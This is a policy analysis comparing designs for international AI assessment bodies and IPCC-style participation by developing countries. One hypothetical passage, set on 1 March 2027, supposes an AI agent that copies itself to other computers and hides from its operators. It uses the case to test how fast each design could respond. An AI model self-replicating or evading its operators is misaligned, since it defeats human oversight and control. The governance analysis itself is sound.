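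Supporters of small groups often reply that some of the most successful agreements began with a few countries and later added more. Their best example is probably the 1987 Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, which Chesterman calls arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

In the mid-1980s a few countries, including the United States, Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden, pushed for cuts in CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In September 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed a treaty to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It could take effect once 11 states accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so it needed most of the large users but not every country.

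The founders gave others reasons to join. Developing countries that used few CFCs could delay their cuts by ten years. Members were also to stop trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside.

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage to the ozone layer and should help pay for the alternatives. In London in 1990, the members agreed to set up a fund for developing countries' costs and gave developing and developed countries equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had ratified the protocol.

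So the late joiners changed the terms, and a treaty that started with 24 states became universal in 22 years. But China and India had leverage that most countries lack, because their growing industries could have undone the founders' cuts. Senegal or Fiji could not have won a fund by staying outside. In AI, India and a few countries with large markets or cheap electricity for data centres might have similar influence.

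The Montreal Protocol is a limited precedent for negotiating in a closed group, because the UN Environment Programme ran the talks and any government could attend. Few countries committed themselves at the start, but Egypt, Kenya and Mexico were among those that signed on the first day. Above all, the United States, one of the largest producers of CFCs, wanted the cuts. On AI, the two decisive states each fear that restraint would help the other, and starting with willing countries would leave out those whose restraint matters most.

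The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gained almost as many members as the ozone treaty, on much less generous terms. It recognises as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, and requires every other member to promise not to acquire one. More than 50 years later that division still stands, and India has never joined, partly because it considers the treaty discriminatory. An AI agreement that let two leaders keep their advantage while others promised not to catch up would resemble this treaty more than the ozone one.

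Governments can also start with every country and few obligations. Chesterman recalls that human rights law developed partly in this way. The Universal Declaration of 1948 was not binding, and states adopted the binding covenants 18 years later. Late joiners were much less of a problem because most states then had taken part from the beginning, but many of today's developing countries were still colonies in 1948 and had no vote. Eighteen years would also be a very long wait for rules on AI.

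## Can one design be both open and quick?

Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published several designs for AI bodies that would involve many governments but work faster than the IPCC. Most divide the work between two reports, between a draft and a final version, or between two groups of countries. Some of the designs share authors, so they are not fully independent. Robert Trager of Oxford University is an author of four, and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote two.

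### A commission for the most advanced AI

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), published a few months before the Bletchley Park summit, Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues described four institutions that governments might create. One was a Commission on Frontier AI ("frontier" AI means the most capable systems at any time). This intergovernmental body, much like the IPCC, would help experts agree on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The other three would set standards, widen access to the technology and do safety research.

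Separating assessment from standard-setting makes sense, since a state that fears new rules might still accept a body that only reports. But the commission was an outline, and it didn't solve the problem of speed. If governments had to approve its findings, as they do at the IPCC, it would face the same delays on a subject that changes much faster than climate science.

### Two reports with different jobs

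After a workshop in July 2024, Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could include every government, keep up with the technology and do rigorous science all at once. They proposed two reports from two bodies.

One would be a UN report, published every few years, that scientists and policymakers would produce together in a process like the IPCC's. It would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, because many countries worry more about missing out on the technology than about losing control of it. Pouget and colleagues also valued the process itself, since the officials involved would meet again in other negotiations on AI.

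The other report would cover only the risks of the most advanced AI, and a separate body would publish it at least once a year. Independent academics would control the text. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would have little other influence. The academics could therefore describe possible future developments, which governments could easily politicise if they helped draft the report.

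Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for the yearly report. The OECD had the best record of producing yearly technical reports, but it would probably not give China an equal place. The network of government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, knew the technology well but had few members, most of them wealthy. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, did best on independence and inclusiveness, but it often raises money one project at a time. Pouget and colleagues advised against giving the UN both reports, because this could compromise the yearly report's speed and independence.

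The two bodies would still need a link. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the UN formally request the yearly report as a contribution to its own, and that the two share advisers or staff. If the link were too close, the yearly report might have to wait for the UN. If the UN relied too heavily on the yearly report, governments with no part in it might reject the UN's report as well.

Even if both bodies worked well, governments might ignore the yearly report because they had no part in it, then receive the UN's report after the facts had changed. The two reports might also contradict each other. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) argues that parallel efforts can damage consensus, because consensus means reaching one collective view. It proposes instead that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, organise debates among researchers and announce where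 they agree.

More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024. This design is open to any scientist who can get there, but no government would have a seat. Bommasani admits that visa problems keep some people away and that the conference depends heavily on industry money, though he thinks good conflict-of-interest rules can manage that dependence. A country with few AI researchers would gain little from this design.

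His objection to parallel work applies best to bodies that answer the same question. Pouget and colleagues propose two reports that would overlap on advanced AI but otherwise cover different topics. They also point out that an outside report can influence the UN without a formal link, as the Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, did after 2006.

### Publishing drafts before governments vote

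The council of 40 states that Oxford researchers proposed during the UN negotiations was part of a larger plan. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, also proposes an expert committee of 15 to 20 people and four working groups of 15 to 20 people each. Together, the committee and working groups would have 75 to 100 experts, about twice as many as the UN Panel has.

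People currently employed by governments or companies could not sit on the expert committee, but each working group could include up to three people with ties to industry. The UN Panel's members from technology companies would therefore have been ineligible for the committee, though people like them could have joined the working groups.

Each working group would publish a report and then an update six months later. It could also write ad hoc reports on urgent subjects. The council or the expert committee could request these, but only the group's chair could commission them. Once the group approved a report, it would publish a draft, and the final version would follow after consultation with the committee. The committee would then combine the groups' findings into an annual report for the Global Dialogue.

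The council would vote only on the annual report. It would need a two-thirds majority to change the experts' wording or to approve the whole report. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, and could presumably add one for each finding it disliked without delaying the report.

So no single state could hold up the report, as it could under the IPCC's consensus rule, but a large minority could. If all 40 members voted, approval would take 27 votes, so 14 states could block it. Fourteen states could also protect the science by stopping the others from deleting a finding.

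A blocked annual report would do less damage here than at the IPCC, because the working groups' drafts would already be public for comparison. But governments might see little point in voting on findings that newspapers had reported months earlier. If approval matters because it makes governments feel responsible for the text, such late approval probably achieves less.

The experts would also have a heavy workload, with working groups meeting every two weeks and together producing at least eight reports and updates a year. Morse and colleagues expect this to drive some people out early, so they would give each group a vice-chair from an established organisation, such as UNESCO or the International Telecommunication Union, to retain experience when members leave. States would have resisted this, since they wanted the UN's agencies to stick to administration. For the group on risks, Morse and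 colleagues suggest a vice-chair from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs the International AI Safety Report, so that the UN could combine the two efforts if it wished.

### Separate tracks for AI summits

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) considered opening the summits that began at Bletchley Park to every country, but recommended a two-track arrangement instead. The summits have no standing scientific panel, although they commissioned the International AI Safety Report.

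Track 1 would handle the governance of advanced AI. Its members would be countries that met criteria such as having strong AI capabilities or jurisdiction over leading developers. The leading AI companies would join too, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would discuss how AI could serve the public interest, with a wider set of countries invited by the host or a committee of Track 1 members. Ministers and technical experts would meet between the yearly summits to respond to new developments.

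This arrangement could bring together the governments and companies that matter most within months of a discovery. But Track 1 countries would choose the hosts and help decide who joined Track 2, so most countries would attend as guests. It also depends on the leading states continuing to agree on what to discuss. Bommasani contrasts Kamala Harris, who told the 2023 summit that governments should address the full spectrum of AI risk, with her successor J.D. Vance, who told the 2025 Paris summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

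The summits' names changed in the same way. The 2023 meeting was the AI Safety Summit, Paris hosted an AI Action Summit, and India's meeting in February 2026 was the AI Impact Summit. Velasco and colleagues had wanted to prevent this drift and warned that a very broad agenda would pull the summits into wider arguments, for example about social media.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Governments with a seat | Who writes | Who approves | How often | How it could fail |
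|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Member governments | Experts | Governments, if it copied the IPCC | Every few years, if it copied the IPCC | Findings arrive too late |
| Two reports: the UN's | All UN members | Scientists, with policymakers | Governments | Every few years | Governments deadlock |
| Two reports: the independent one | None; they may endorse the questions | Independent academics | The authors | At least yearly | Governments ignore it, or the host loses its funding |
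| Oxford panel | 40, elected for three years | 75 to 100 experts | Experts for drafts; two thirds of the council for the annual report | Yearly, with half-yearly and ad hoc reports | 14 states withhold approval, or experts leave |
| Two-track summits | Leading AI states; others as guests | Nobody; the summits rely on outside reports | Not applicable | Yearly, with meetings in between | Leading states lose interest in the subject |
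| UN Panel as built | None | 40 experts | The experts | Yearly, with briefs | Governments feel no commitment to it, or the Assembly ends it |

### Do the two reports already exist?

The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel roughly divide the subject between them. The Safety Report comes out about once a year and covers the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN Panel covers AI more broadly, including its benefits. Pouget and colleagues recommended almost the same division. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, whose preliminary report cites the Safety Report as evidence of how quickly AI is advancing.

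But they wanted governments to help shape the UN's report over several years, and the Assembly instead created a panel of independent experts that reports annually. Both reports therefore resemble the quick, expert-led one in their plan, and no one is producing the slow one that governments would endorse.

Pouget and colleagues had warned against this outcome because they thought a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the material on AI risks and waste the UN's main advantage, its universal membership. The dilution has not happened so far, and critics of the preliminary report complained that it paid too much attention to advanced AI and catastrophic risks. The warning about membership looks better founded, since governments debated the findings in Geneva but none has formally accepted them.

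The link between the two reports is also weaker than Pouget and colleagues recommended. The resolution that created the UN Panel does not mention the Safety Report, and lets the Panel consult outside experts only "informally". Much of the coordination probably depends on Bengio, and a successor in either post might not continue it. The Safety Report still lacks the permanent international home they wanted, because a British government institute runs it.

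Having Bengio in both posts makes it easier to avoid contradictions and duplicated work. It also means governments should not treat agreement between the two reports as two fully independent findings. He has less control over the UN Panel's text than over the Safety Report's, but if he gives too much weight to one kind of risk, that error may appear in both.

Producing two reports on overlapping subjects also takes a lot of expert time. The Safety Report's interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024), had 75 contributors. The first full edition had 96, and Bommasani says it took more than 100 people many months, counting administrative staff. He argues that the team should keep to reviewing evidence because it has no spare capacity for building consensus.

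### A serious new risk in March

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 independent researchers publish strong evidence that a widely used kind of AI agent can copy itself to other computers and hide from the people running it. Suppose also that each design has been operating since August 2025, when the Assembly created the UN Panel.

If the UN Panel worked as quickly as it did on the Hugging Face breach, it could publish a brief between late March and early May. The discovery could also go into the Panel's annual report, due in time for the Global Dialogue on 3 and 4 May. With a cutoff like the preliminary report's, a report released in late April could probably include a discovery from 1 March, but perhaps not one from 31 March. Governments would not have approved either text. At most, they would have discussed the subject with the co-chairs at an Assembly session.

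The Oxford panel's working group on risks could start at its next fortnightly meeting. If it wrote as quickly as the UN Panel, it would release a public draft in April, and the expert committee could discuss it at its next monthly meeting. Governments would not have voted on that draft. The council would probably already have the annual report, so unless 27 states agreed to insert the finding, it would wait until the spring of 2028, by which time 40 governments would have had a say.

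Under the two-report plan, the quick report would be much slower than this. On the Safety Report's calendar, it would appear in February 2028, eleven months after the discovery, though an update could come out first. Governments would have endorsed only the questions. The UN's report would take until the second half of 2028 at the pace of IPBES, the biodiversity platform, and until at least 2030 at the IPCC's. All 193 member states could have had a say, but they would have agreed on the outline before anyone had heard of the problem, so the report might have no natural place for it. A commission on frontier AI would face the same timetable if it copied the IPCC.

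The summits would not publish an assessment. Within months, Track 1 governments could meet the company that built the agent and perhaps persuade it to change the system. In this case that might do more good than a report. Countries outside Track 1 would learn only what the members chose to tell them, even if the agent was running on computers in their own hospitals and banks.

None of these designs would give the public an early assessment that governments had already approved, but in an emergency this seems a small loss. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Their approval in the first few weeks would therefore add little scientific scrutiny. Their officials would gain more from a briefing where they could question the authors.

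If a finding later turned out to be wrong, the UN Panel would have to publicly correct a brief that had gone out with little outside review. The Oxford panel would have called its text a draft and could fix the mistake in the final version. The slower reports might never have included it. Quick drafts therefore suit urgent subjects. The UN Panel already plans briefs on several less urgent subjects, including AI in the courts and in financial markets, and it could give those more time and more reviewers.

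### When the UN design could change

On 16 October 2026, the General Assembly's president appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea to co-chair the second Global Dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The centre, a research group at New York University, says they have a harder task than their predecessors, who mainly had to hold a meeting and summarise it.

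The new co-chairs have to consult governments and reach "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The consultations are formally about governance, not the Panel. But the first co-chairs reported that governments still disagree about the "institutional forms" of AI governance, so a government that wants a different kind of panel can use the consultations to say so.

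Only the Assembly can change the Panel's terms. Its resolution says that it "may" consider and decide on their continuation during the review. The resolution sets no expiry date, so the natural reading is that the Panel carries on if the Assembly does nothing, though a hostile government could argue that the mandate needs renewing. By September 2027 governments should have the preliminary report, one full annual report and a number of briefs to judge the Panel by.

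The Group of 77 could use the review to ask again for a plenary of governments, and it has enough members to win a vote. In 2025 it accepted a compromise, perhaps because a panel that rich countries opposed would struggle to get experts and information from them. It also can't count on all its members' votes, since many seem to have been absent when the Assembly appointed the Panel.

Another possibility is to follow Pouget and colleagues and have the UN Panel produce the slow report that governments approve, leaving the quick one to the Safety Report. This would be risky while the Safety Report depends on the UK for its money and secretariat, because there might be no quick report if the UK withdrew. Pouget and colleagues thought that if only one process were possible, it should probably be a scientific report led by the UN.

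The Panel can make smaller changes without waiting for the Assembly. The resolution lets the Panel set up working groups as needed and does not forbid it from publishing a draft for written comment by governments and outside experts. For a report coming out in late April 2027, the Panel would need to publish the draft by mid-March to allow four weeks for comments and two for replies. All 193 governments could then object before the final report came out, but none could block it.

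Giving governments seats would take much longer. The present members serve until February 2029, and the simplest time to bring in a new structure would be when their successors are appointed. If the Assembly decided on one in September 2027, it would have about 17 months to write the rules, compared with the eight months it took to negotiate the current ones.

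## How far do developing countries take part when membership is open?

The IPCC has been open to every state since 1988, so its records are the best evidence of how far developing countries take part when membership is open. Their scientists now make up about half of its authors, compared with very few in 1990. Their governments have made less progress in the plenary. About 120 of the 195 members attend a typical session and only about 40 take an active part, according to Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*.

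### Who writes the reports

Men from North America and Western Europe wrote most of the first assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC (2009) gives the secretariat's count of lead authors for the next three assessments, by the country in which they worked. The IPCC's *Progress Reports Gender Action Team* (2026) reports that 51.4 per cent of the 664 authors for the seventh assessment are from developing countries or economies in transition (mostly former communist states). Carbon Brief's *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* gives two other counts of the same authors.

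| Assessment | Share of authors | Whom the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Second (1995) | 20.5% | People working in developing countries |
| Third (2001) | 30.1% | People working in developing countries |
| Fourth (2007) | 29.7% | People working in developing countries |
| Seventh (due by 2029) | 42% | People working in the global South |
| Seventh | 50% | Citizens of countries in the global South |
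| Seventh | 51.4% | People from developing countries or economies in transition |

The 42 per cent is the figure to compare with the earlier ones, because all four are based on where authors work. By that measure, the share has roughly doubled since 1995. The comparison is inexact because Carbon Brief's "global South" differs somewhat from the secretariat's list of developing countries.

The IPCC doesn't say whether its 51.4 per cent refers to citizenship or workplace, but it probably refers to citizenship, because it is so close to Carbon Brief's citizenship figure. The IPCC attributes 15.7 per cent of authors, about 104 people, to Africa, but Carbon Brief found only about 70 who work there. If the IPCC counted citizens, roughly a third of the African authors work on other continents.

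The UK and the United States still supply the most authors, with 59 and 55, followed by Australia with 34, Germany with 32 and China with 29. These figures are also based on workplace, and 28 of the UK's 59 authors are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Counting by workplace can also overstate developing countries' participation. Saudi institutions have 13 authors, including an employee of the oil company Saudi Aramco, but only five are Saudi citizens.

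Averages for "developing countries" also hide how few authors come from the poorest ones. Standring reports in his chapter for De Pryck and Hulme that only 14 per cent of authors for the sixth assessment came from countries the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income. About half the world's people live in those countries. He attributes part of the overall rise to lobbying by Brazil, China and India and to the growth of science in countries like these three.

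In *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why*, Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011) found that 45 per cent of countries had supplied no authors for the panel's first four assessments, and that Europe and North America accounted for 73 per cent of participation. Using regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate influence of several factors, they found that national income (GDP) was one of those linked to participation.

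The number of countries with IPCC authors doesn't seem to have grown much lately. Carbon Brief's *The gender, nationality and institution of IPCC AR6 scientists* reports 90 nationalities among the sixth assessment's authors, and the seventh assessment's authors come from 90 countries. So more than half of the IPCC's members have no author in the current round, even though the global South's share of authors is at a record high. Most of the recent rise in that share must have come from countries that already took part.

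Where authors studied and built their careers also matters. Esteve Corbera, a social scientist in Barcelona, and three colleagues examined the careers and joint publications of people who wrote the fifth assessment's volume on cutting emissions. Many had passed through the same few institutions, including the World Bank and the UN's food and environment agencies, according to the STEPS Centre's summary of the study, *Who writes international climate change reports?* Corbera adds that scientists often get the most prestigious training at northern universities, which favour certain sources of knowledge. An author from Ghana with a doctorate from Stanford adds a nationality and knowledge of Ghana, but may not add much variety of method.

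### Who has influence over the text

Being listed as an author doesn't guarantee much say over a chapter. In *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (2021), Standring and Rolf Lidskog found that teams had become more diverse, but that this was only partly true of the senior authors who run them. In *Narrowing the climate field* (2017), Hughes and Matthew Paterson used publication data and a survey of authors to conclude that a small group dominated the volume Corbera's team had studied.

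Experience probably explains part of this. Of the 20 authors in Corbera's study who published most with one another, 85 per cent had worked on at least one earlier assessment and half had worked on three or more. People who joined early know the procedures and each other, and most of them came from rich countries. An open body that starts with few members from developing countries may therefore take decades to correct the imbalance, even if it later chooses new authors fairly.

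Hughes and colleagues report that some authors from developing countries drop out as the workload grows but stay on the chapter's author list. The IPCC doesn't appear to publish a count of these people, so developing countries could be doing much less than 42 per cent of the writing.

Developing countries are better represented in the organisation's leadership. Scientists from developed countries held the chair for the first three assessments. In 2002 the plenary had to vote on the position for the first time, and Rajendra Pachauri of India replaced Robert Watson. The Bush administration opposed Watson because he advocated action on climate change, but many governments also thought it was a developing country's turn. Each working group now has at least one co-chair from a developing country.

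### Whose research the reports cite

Assessment authors work from published research, most of which comes from rich countries. Carbon Brief looked at about 1,300 authors of the 100 most cited climate papers of 2016 to 2020. About 90 per cent worked in North America, Europe or Australia, and fewer than 1 per cent in Africa, according to VBIO's *Climate change*. The IPCC reads far more than these 100 papers, so its references are probably less skewed towards rich countries.

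In a 2009 survey by the IPCC secretariat, only one of 20 governments from developing countries or economies in transition thought the IPCC's reports represented its research well, compared with six of 15 from developed countries. Eight of the 20 said the reports did not represent their research at all. China blamed the small number of Chinese lead authors and the IPCC's limited use of work in languages other than English.

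Some of the missing evidence is in "grey literature", such as government reports that no journal has reviewed. Chile hired a consulting firm to find and classify what the country had produced on climate change between 2000 and 2008. But one developed country wanted the IPCC to exclude most grey literature in languages other than English, arguing that it made open review harder. Both positions are reasonable. Reviewers can't check a report they can't read, but excluding such reports would leave the assessment with less information about Chile.

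### Who comes to the plenary, and who speaks

Thirty countries sent delegates to the first IPCC plenary in 1988. The IPCC recorded 108, 132 and 103 heads of delegation at the three plenaries before March 2026, so between a half and two thirds of its members came. At the last of these, in Lima in October 2025, it counted 115 participants from Europe and 39 from Africa, although Africa has more countries.

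Attendance depends heavily on where a plenary is held. South America had 49 participants in Lima but only 13 and 15 at the two previous plenaries, and Asia had about twice as many in Hangzhou as at either of the other two. The regional figures for Hangzhou add up to more than the stated total, so they are only a rough guide. A nearby plenary costs less to reach, and the host usually sends a large delegation. But many poorer countries don't have the facilities to host a big meeting.

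Fewer delegations speak than attend. Hughes watched the 2010 plenary in Busan, South Korea, and recorded who spoke and for how long. The ten most frequent speakers made 64 per cent of the interventions. Saudi Arabia, with 33 interventions, was the only developing country among the ten. The United States made 50 and Switzerland 43. The Swiss delegation spoke for longest, about 81 minutes, and Brazil came tenth by speaking time.

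Switzerland's prominence shows that a country with a small population can be heard. Switzerland had a member on the Bureau and hosted the office that supported the working group on physical science. Seven of the ten countries that spoke most often had a Bureau member. Delegates from those seven could attend Bureau meetings and learn in advance what the plenary would discuss.

The room in Busan was less than half full, and some delegates from developing countries came and went during the proceedings. A long-standing observer told Hughes that for some of them the trip was probably a political favour and they had "come for the shopping". Hughes thinks such comments overlook what it takes to join a technical debate. Even a conscientious delegate has little to say about a draft if their ministry had nobody to read it.

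The 2009 survey supports her. Six of 19 governments from developing countries or economies in transition had carried out no government review of the third or fourth assessment reports, compared with two of 16 from developed countries. Ministries may also send a different person each time, who has to learn the procedure from the beginning.

The group of active countries hasn't grown noticeably since then. In 2009 the IPCC estimated that about a quarter of its members, nearly 50 countries, were active participants. Hughes and colleagues now put the figure at about 40. The active group includes Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia, which are among the most vocal members. The Global Dialogue on AI, which drew 163 delegations to Geneva, could easily follow the same pattern.

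### What keeps people away

The 2009 survey is still one of the few that put the same questions to rich and poor governments. The IPCC's secretariat emailed it to the office in each country that deals with the IPCC and allowed nine days for replies. It received only 38 replies, 22 of them from developing countries or economies in transition. Countries with the weakest offices were probably the least likely to answer, so the survey may understate their difficulties. Because the survey is old, the table combines it with the more recent interviews and research that Hughes and colleagues drew on.

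| Barrier | Evidence | Could money for travel remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching meetings | Several governments asked for more financial support | Yes |
| Leaving before the end | Delegates on travel grants may have to go home when plenaries overrun | Yes, if the grant covers extra nights |
| Unpaid time | Some authors drop out as the work increases | No |
| Language | 5 of 22 governments called it a significant barrier at meetings; 9 of 22 said it made the reports harder to use | No |
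| Visas | The survey didn't ask | Only the fee, not a refusal |
| Weak national contact points | 7 of 14 governments nominated no authors for the fourth assessment, against 1 of 11 developed countries | No |
| Poor access to journals and the internet | Some authors relied on colleagues to send them papers | No |
| Little local research and data | 8 of 20 governments said their region had too little literature to assess; 17 of 21 lacked data | No |

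Travel money could fully solve only two of the eight. It may still be necessary, since a scientist who can't reach a meeting gains nothing from good interpretation there. But a government that receives travel money may still have no draft comments to bring and no local studies to cite.

The national contact point matters early, because experts who don't hear about the call for authors can't apply. *Order of scientific assessment* notes that nominations stay open for only about three months and that some qualified people don't know about them or live in countries that nominate nobody. In developing countries, the contact is more often in the weather service than in the ministry that negotiates on climate. Even an efficient contact point may not get its experts chosen. The Central African Republic nominated seven experts for the fourth assessment, and the IPCC chose none.

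Time is probably the hardest barrier to see, because people who can't spare it often don't apply. Senior authors from rich countries frequently have research assistants paid for by their governments or universities, while their counterparts in poorer countries usually don't. One government told the secretariat that the IPCC should pay experts and reviewers from developing countries for their work. Others asked for money to cover authors' time.

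The language figures are probably too low. The secretariat appears to have sent the questionnaire in English, to officials who already corresponded in English for their job. Scientists who struggle with English would have had little chance to say so. One African government pointed out that much relevant research in its region is in French.

Eight of 19 governments in the poorer group said that computing power or internet access limited their participation, but so did six of 16 developed countries. A clearer gap appeared when the pandemic moved author meetings online and some authors in developing countries lost touch with the process altogether. Video meetings save the cost of flights, but they make participation depend on an internet connection that rich universities take for granted.

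### Where the UN Panel's members work

Some of these barriers are lower at the UN Panel, because scientists could apply without a government's help and members meet mostly by video. But the work is unpaid, and a yearly report is hard to combine with a full teaching load.

The membership is consistent with this. Of the 19 members from the Group of 77 and China, six hold posts at universities in rich countries, according to the United Nations list. Four of the six are African, including Rita Orji of Nigeria, who works in Canada, and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso, who works in Luxembourg. The other two are Hoda Heidari of Iran, at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, at Washington University in St. Louis. The six do not include Maria Ressa, who teaches at Columbia but also co-founded Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines.

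Of the Panel's members, 48 per cent are nationals of these developing countries, but at most 33 per cent work in them. The 33 per cent may be too high because the biographies don't say where the members from Pakistan and Cabo Verde are based. The gap is at least 15 percentage points, compared with eight for the IPCC's seventh assessment, though the comparison is rough because the groupings differ and the Panel has only 40 members.

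### Individuals or institutions?

The critic in Envoy, who complained that the Panel includes people but not their countries' institutions, had seen a similar pattern at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Senior officials from developing countries took part in the agency's discussions, but their countries often had too few trained scientists to make use of them. Talented people went abroad to study, and poor funding and few jobs at home discouraged them from returning.

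The argument has some support inside the IPCC. In September 2025 it held an expert meeting on diversity, and a draft of the recommendations proposes that the Bureau consider selecting authors by residence instead of citizenship. The draft describes authors who live and work in poorer countries as ambassadors for the IPCC there, and says that selecting by residence would add local and national perspectives. It also warns that some of the travel money for developing countries may be going to institutions in rich ones. The participants didn't agree on everything, so this is still only a proposal.

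The strongest reason to care where participants live is that they pass on what they learn mostly to students and colleagues nearby. Somebody who has spent three years on an assessment knows how to weigh conflicting studies and which questions experts disagree about. Heidari will share that knowledge mostly with people in Pittsburgh. A ministry can also more easily invite a professor from the local university to explain a report than reach one on another continent.

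But the line between individuals and institutions isn't as clear as the criticism suggests. Bissyandé co-founded an AI centre at Joseph Ki-Zerbo University in Burkina Faso, and his post in Luxembourg may well make him more useful to it, because it gives him research money and contacts that few people in Ouagadougou have. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, the Ethiopian member, by contrast, works in Africa but for Microsoft, at a laboratory in Kenya.

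A strict rule that members must work in the country they come from would affect the poorest countries most. Of the Panel's four members from least developed countries, only Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, at Makerere University in Uganda, works in her own country. The UN might have found replacements for the other three among its 2,600 applicants. Or it might have given their seats to people from Brazil, India or South Africa, whose universities can already support such work, leaving the Panel without members from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia or Senegal.

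A list of nationalities therefore exaggerates how far developing countries take part, although members who live abroad are not merely symbolic. The IPCC publishes its authors' citizenship and country of work, so readers can compare them. The UN lists only the Panel members' nationalities, so readers have to look for their workplaces in the biographies.

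## What do travel grants and training achieve?

The IPCC began paying for delegates from poorer countries to attend its plenaries in its early years. Its first chair, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, said at the time that many countries, especially developing ones, "simply do not trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated". The IPCC responded by setting up a trust fund. According to Hughes's chapter in De Pryck and Hulme, the fund pays for one representative of each developing country and each economy in transition to attend the plenary, and for authors from those countries to attend writing meetings.

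Only 30 countries sent delegates to the IPCC's first plenary in 1988, whereas about half of its 195 members now send them regularly, according to Hughes. The fund probably explains only part of this increase, because climate change also became a much bigger subject in diplomacy, and some of these countries would have come anyway. Since the IPCC still pays for travel, its record can't show whether they would keep coming without help.

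### How the IPCC scheme works

Governments choose their own delegates, the secretariat arranges the travel, and the plenary sets the budget. The IPCC's *Cost implications of extending additional Trust Fund support* (2025) gives a standard cost of 4,000 Swiss francs per journey and allows for 120 journeys to each plenary.

Not everyone uses the offer of paid travel. The fund paid for 104 of the 420 participants at the plenary in Hangzhou in early 2025, according to the IPCC's *Progress Report by the Secretariat* (2025). The 104 include secretariat staff and translators, so at least 16 of the budgeted journeys went unused. Some eligible countries may have paid for themselves, the Chinese hosts had no need to travel, and other countries probably had nobody to send.

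The fund also pays for travel to meetings of the Bureau, the elected group that gives scientific direction. In February 2026 it supported 18 of the 62 people at a Bureau session in Geneva, according to IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026). This may be the most useful travel it funds, since countries with a Bureau member tend to speak most in the plenary.

Deciding which authors qualify is harder. IPCC's *Matters related to travel by participants and arrangements for meetings* (2013) describes three tests that the technical support units were using: citizenship, main residence and the country of the author's employer. These tests can conflict. For example, a Kenyan professor who lives and works in Toronto passes the first and fails the other two. Experts nominated by international organisations usually got no funding, whatever their nationality. The secretariat told governments that the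 confusion might be preventing some people from taking part, and asked them for a formal definition.

ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, used a clearer rule for its expert group on AI in health. Applicants had to live officially in a developing country, and each organisation could send one person. This reserves the money for people who work in poorer countries, but it would exclude the African members of the UN Panel who work in Europe or North America. ITU awarded grants only after donors' money had arrived.

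In a survey of travellers on the IPCC's scheme that began in 2012, many of the 133 respondents were unhappy with slow replies, long stopovers and itineraries that ignored their other commitments. The plenary had already noted that travel plans seemed to take account of little except cost. This matters more for volunteers than for diplomats, since a lecturer who loses two days to a cheap route has to make up the teaching. Auditors from the World Meteorological Organization reviewed IPCC meetings in 2013. The issues that the secretariat reported from their audit concerned budgets, expenses, eligibility and the environmental effects of flying, not whether the travellers had any effect on the meetings.

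### How other UN schemes compare

The UN has many similar arrangements for the states it classes as least developed. The table draws on the list in the UN's *Support for travel to attend international conferences and meetings* and on the IPCC and ITU rules.

| Meeting | Who qualifies | Travellers | What the scheme pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC plenary | Developing countries and economies in transition | One per country | Flight and daily allowance |
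| UN General Assembly, regular session | Least developed countries | Up to five per country | Flight only |
| Major UN conferences and ministerial meetings | Least developed countries | Up to two per country | Flight, daily allowance and transfers |
| World Health Assembly | Least developed countries | One per country | Economy flight |
| UN climate negotiations | Mainly countries with low GDP per person | One extra for least developed countries and small island states | Support for taking part |
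| ITU group on AI in health | Experts living in developing countries | One per organisation | A travel grant, if donors have paid |

The General Assembly's scheme looks the most generous, but it doesn't cover hotels and meals, which can cost more than the flight. When the IPCC met in Geneva in June 2012, it spent about 115,000 francs on tickets for 86 people and 199,000 on their daily allowances. A ministry that accepts five free flights to New York therefore still has to pay most of the cost of a long stay. The flights also do little for ordinary meetings in the middle of the session, such as the February 2026 vote on the UN Panel, for which countries mostly depend on diplomats already living in New York.

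Sensibly, the General Assembly lets countries that become too rich for free flights ask to keep them for up to three years after leaving the least developed category. Most other schemes have no single rule on this, so a country's support depends on whether the scheme also covers other groups it belongs to, such as small island states or lower-middle-income countries.

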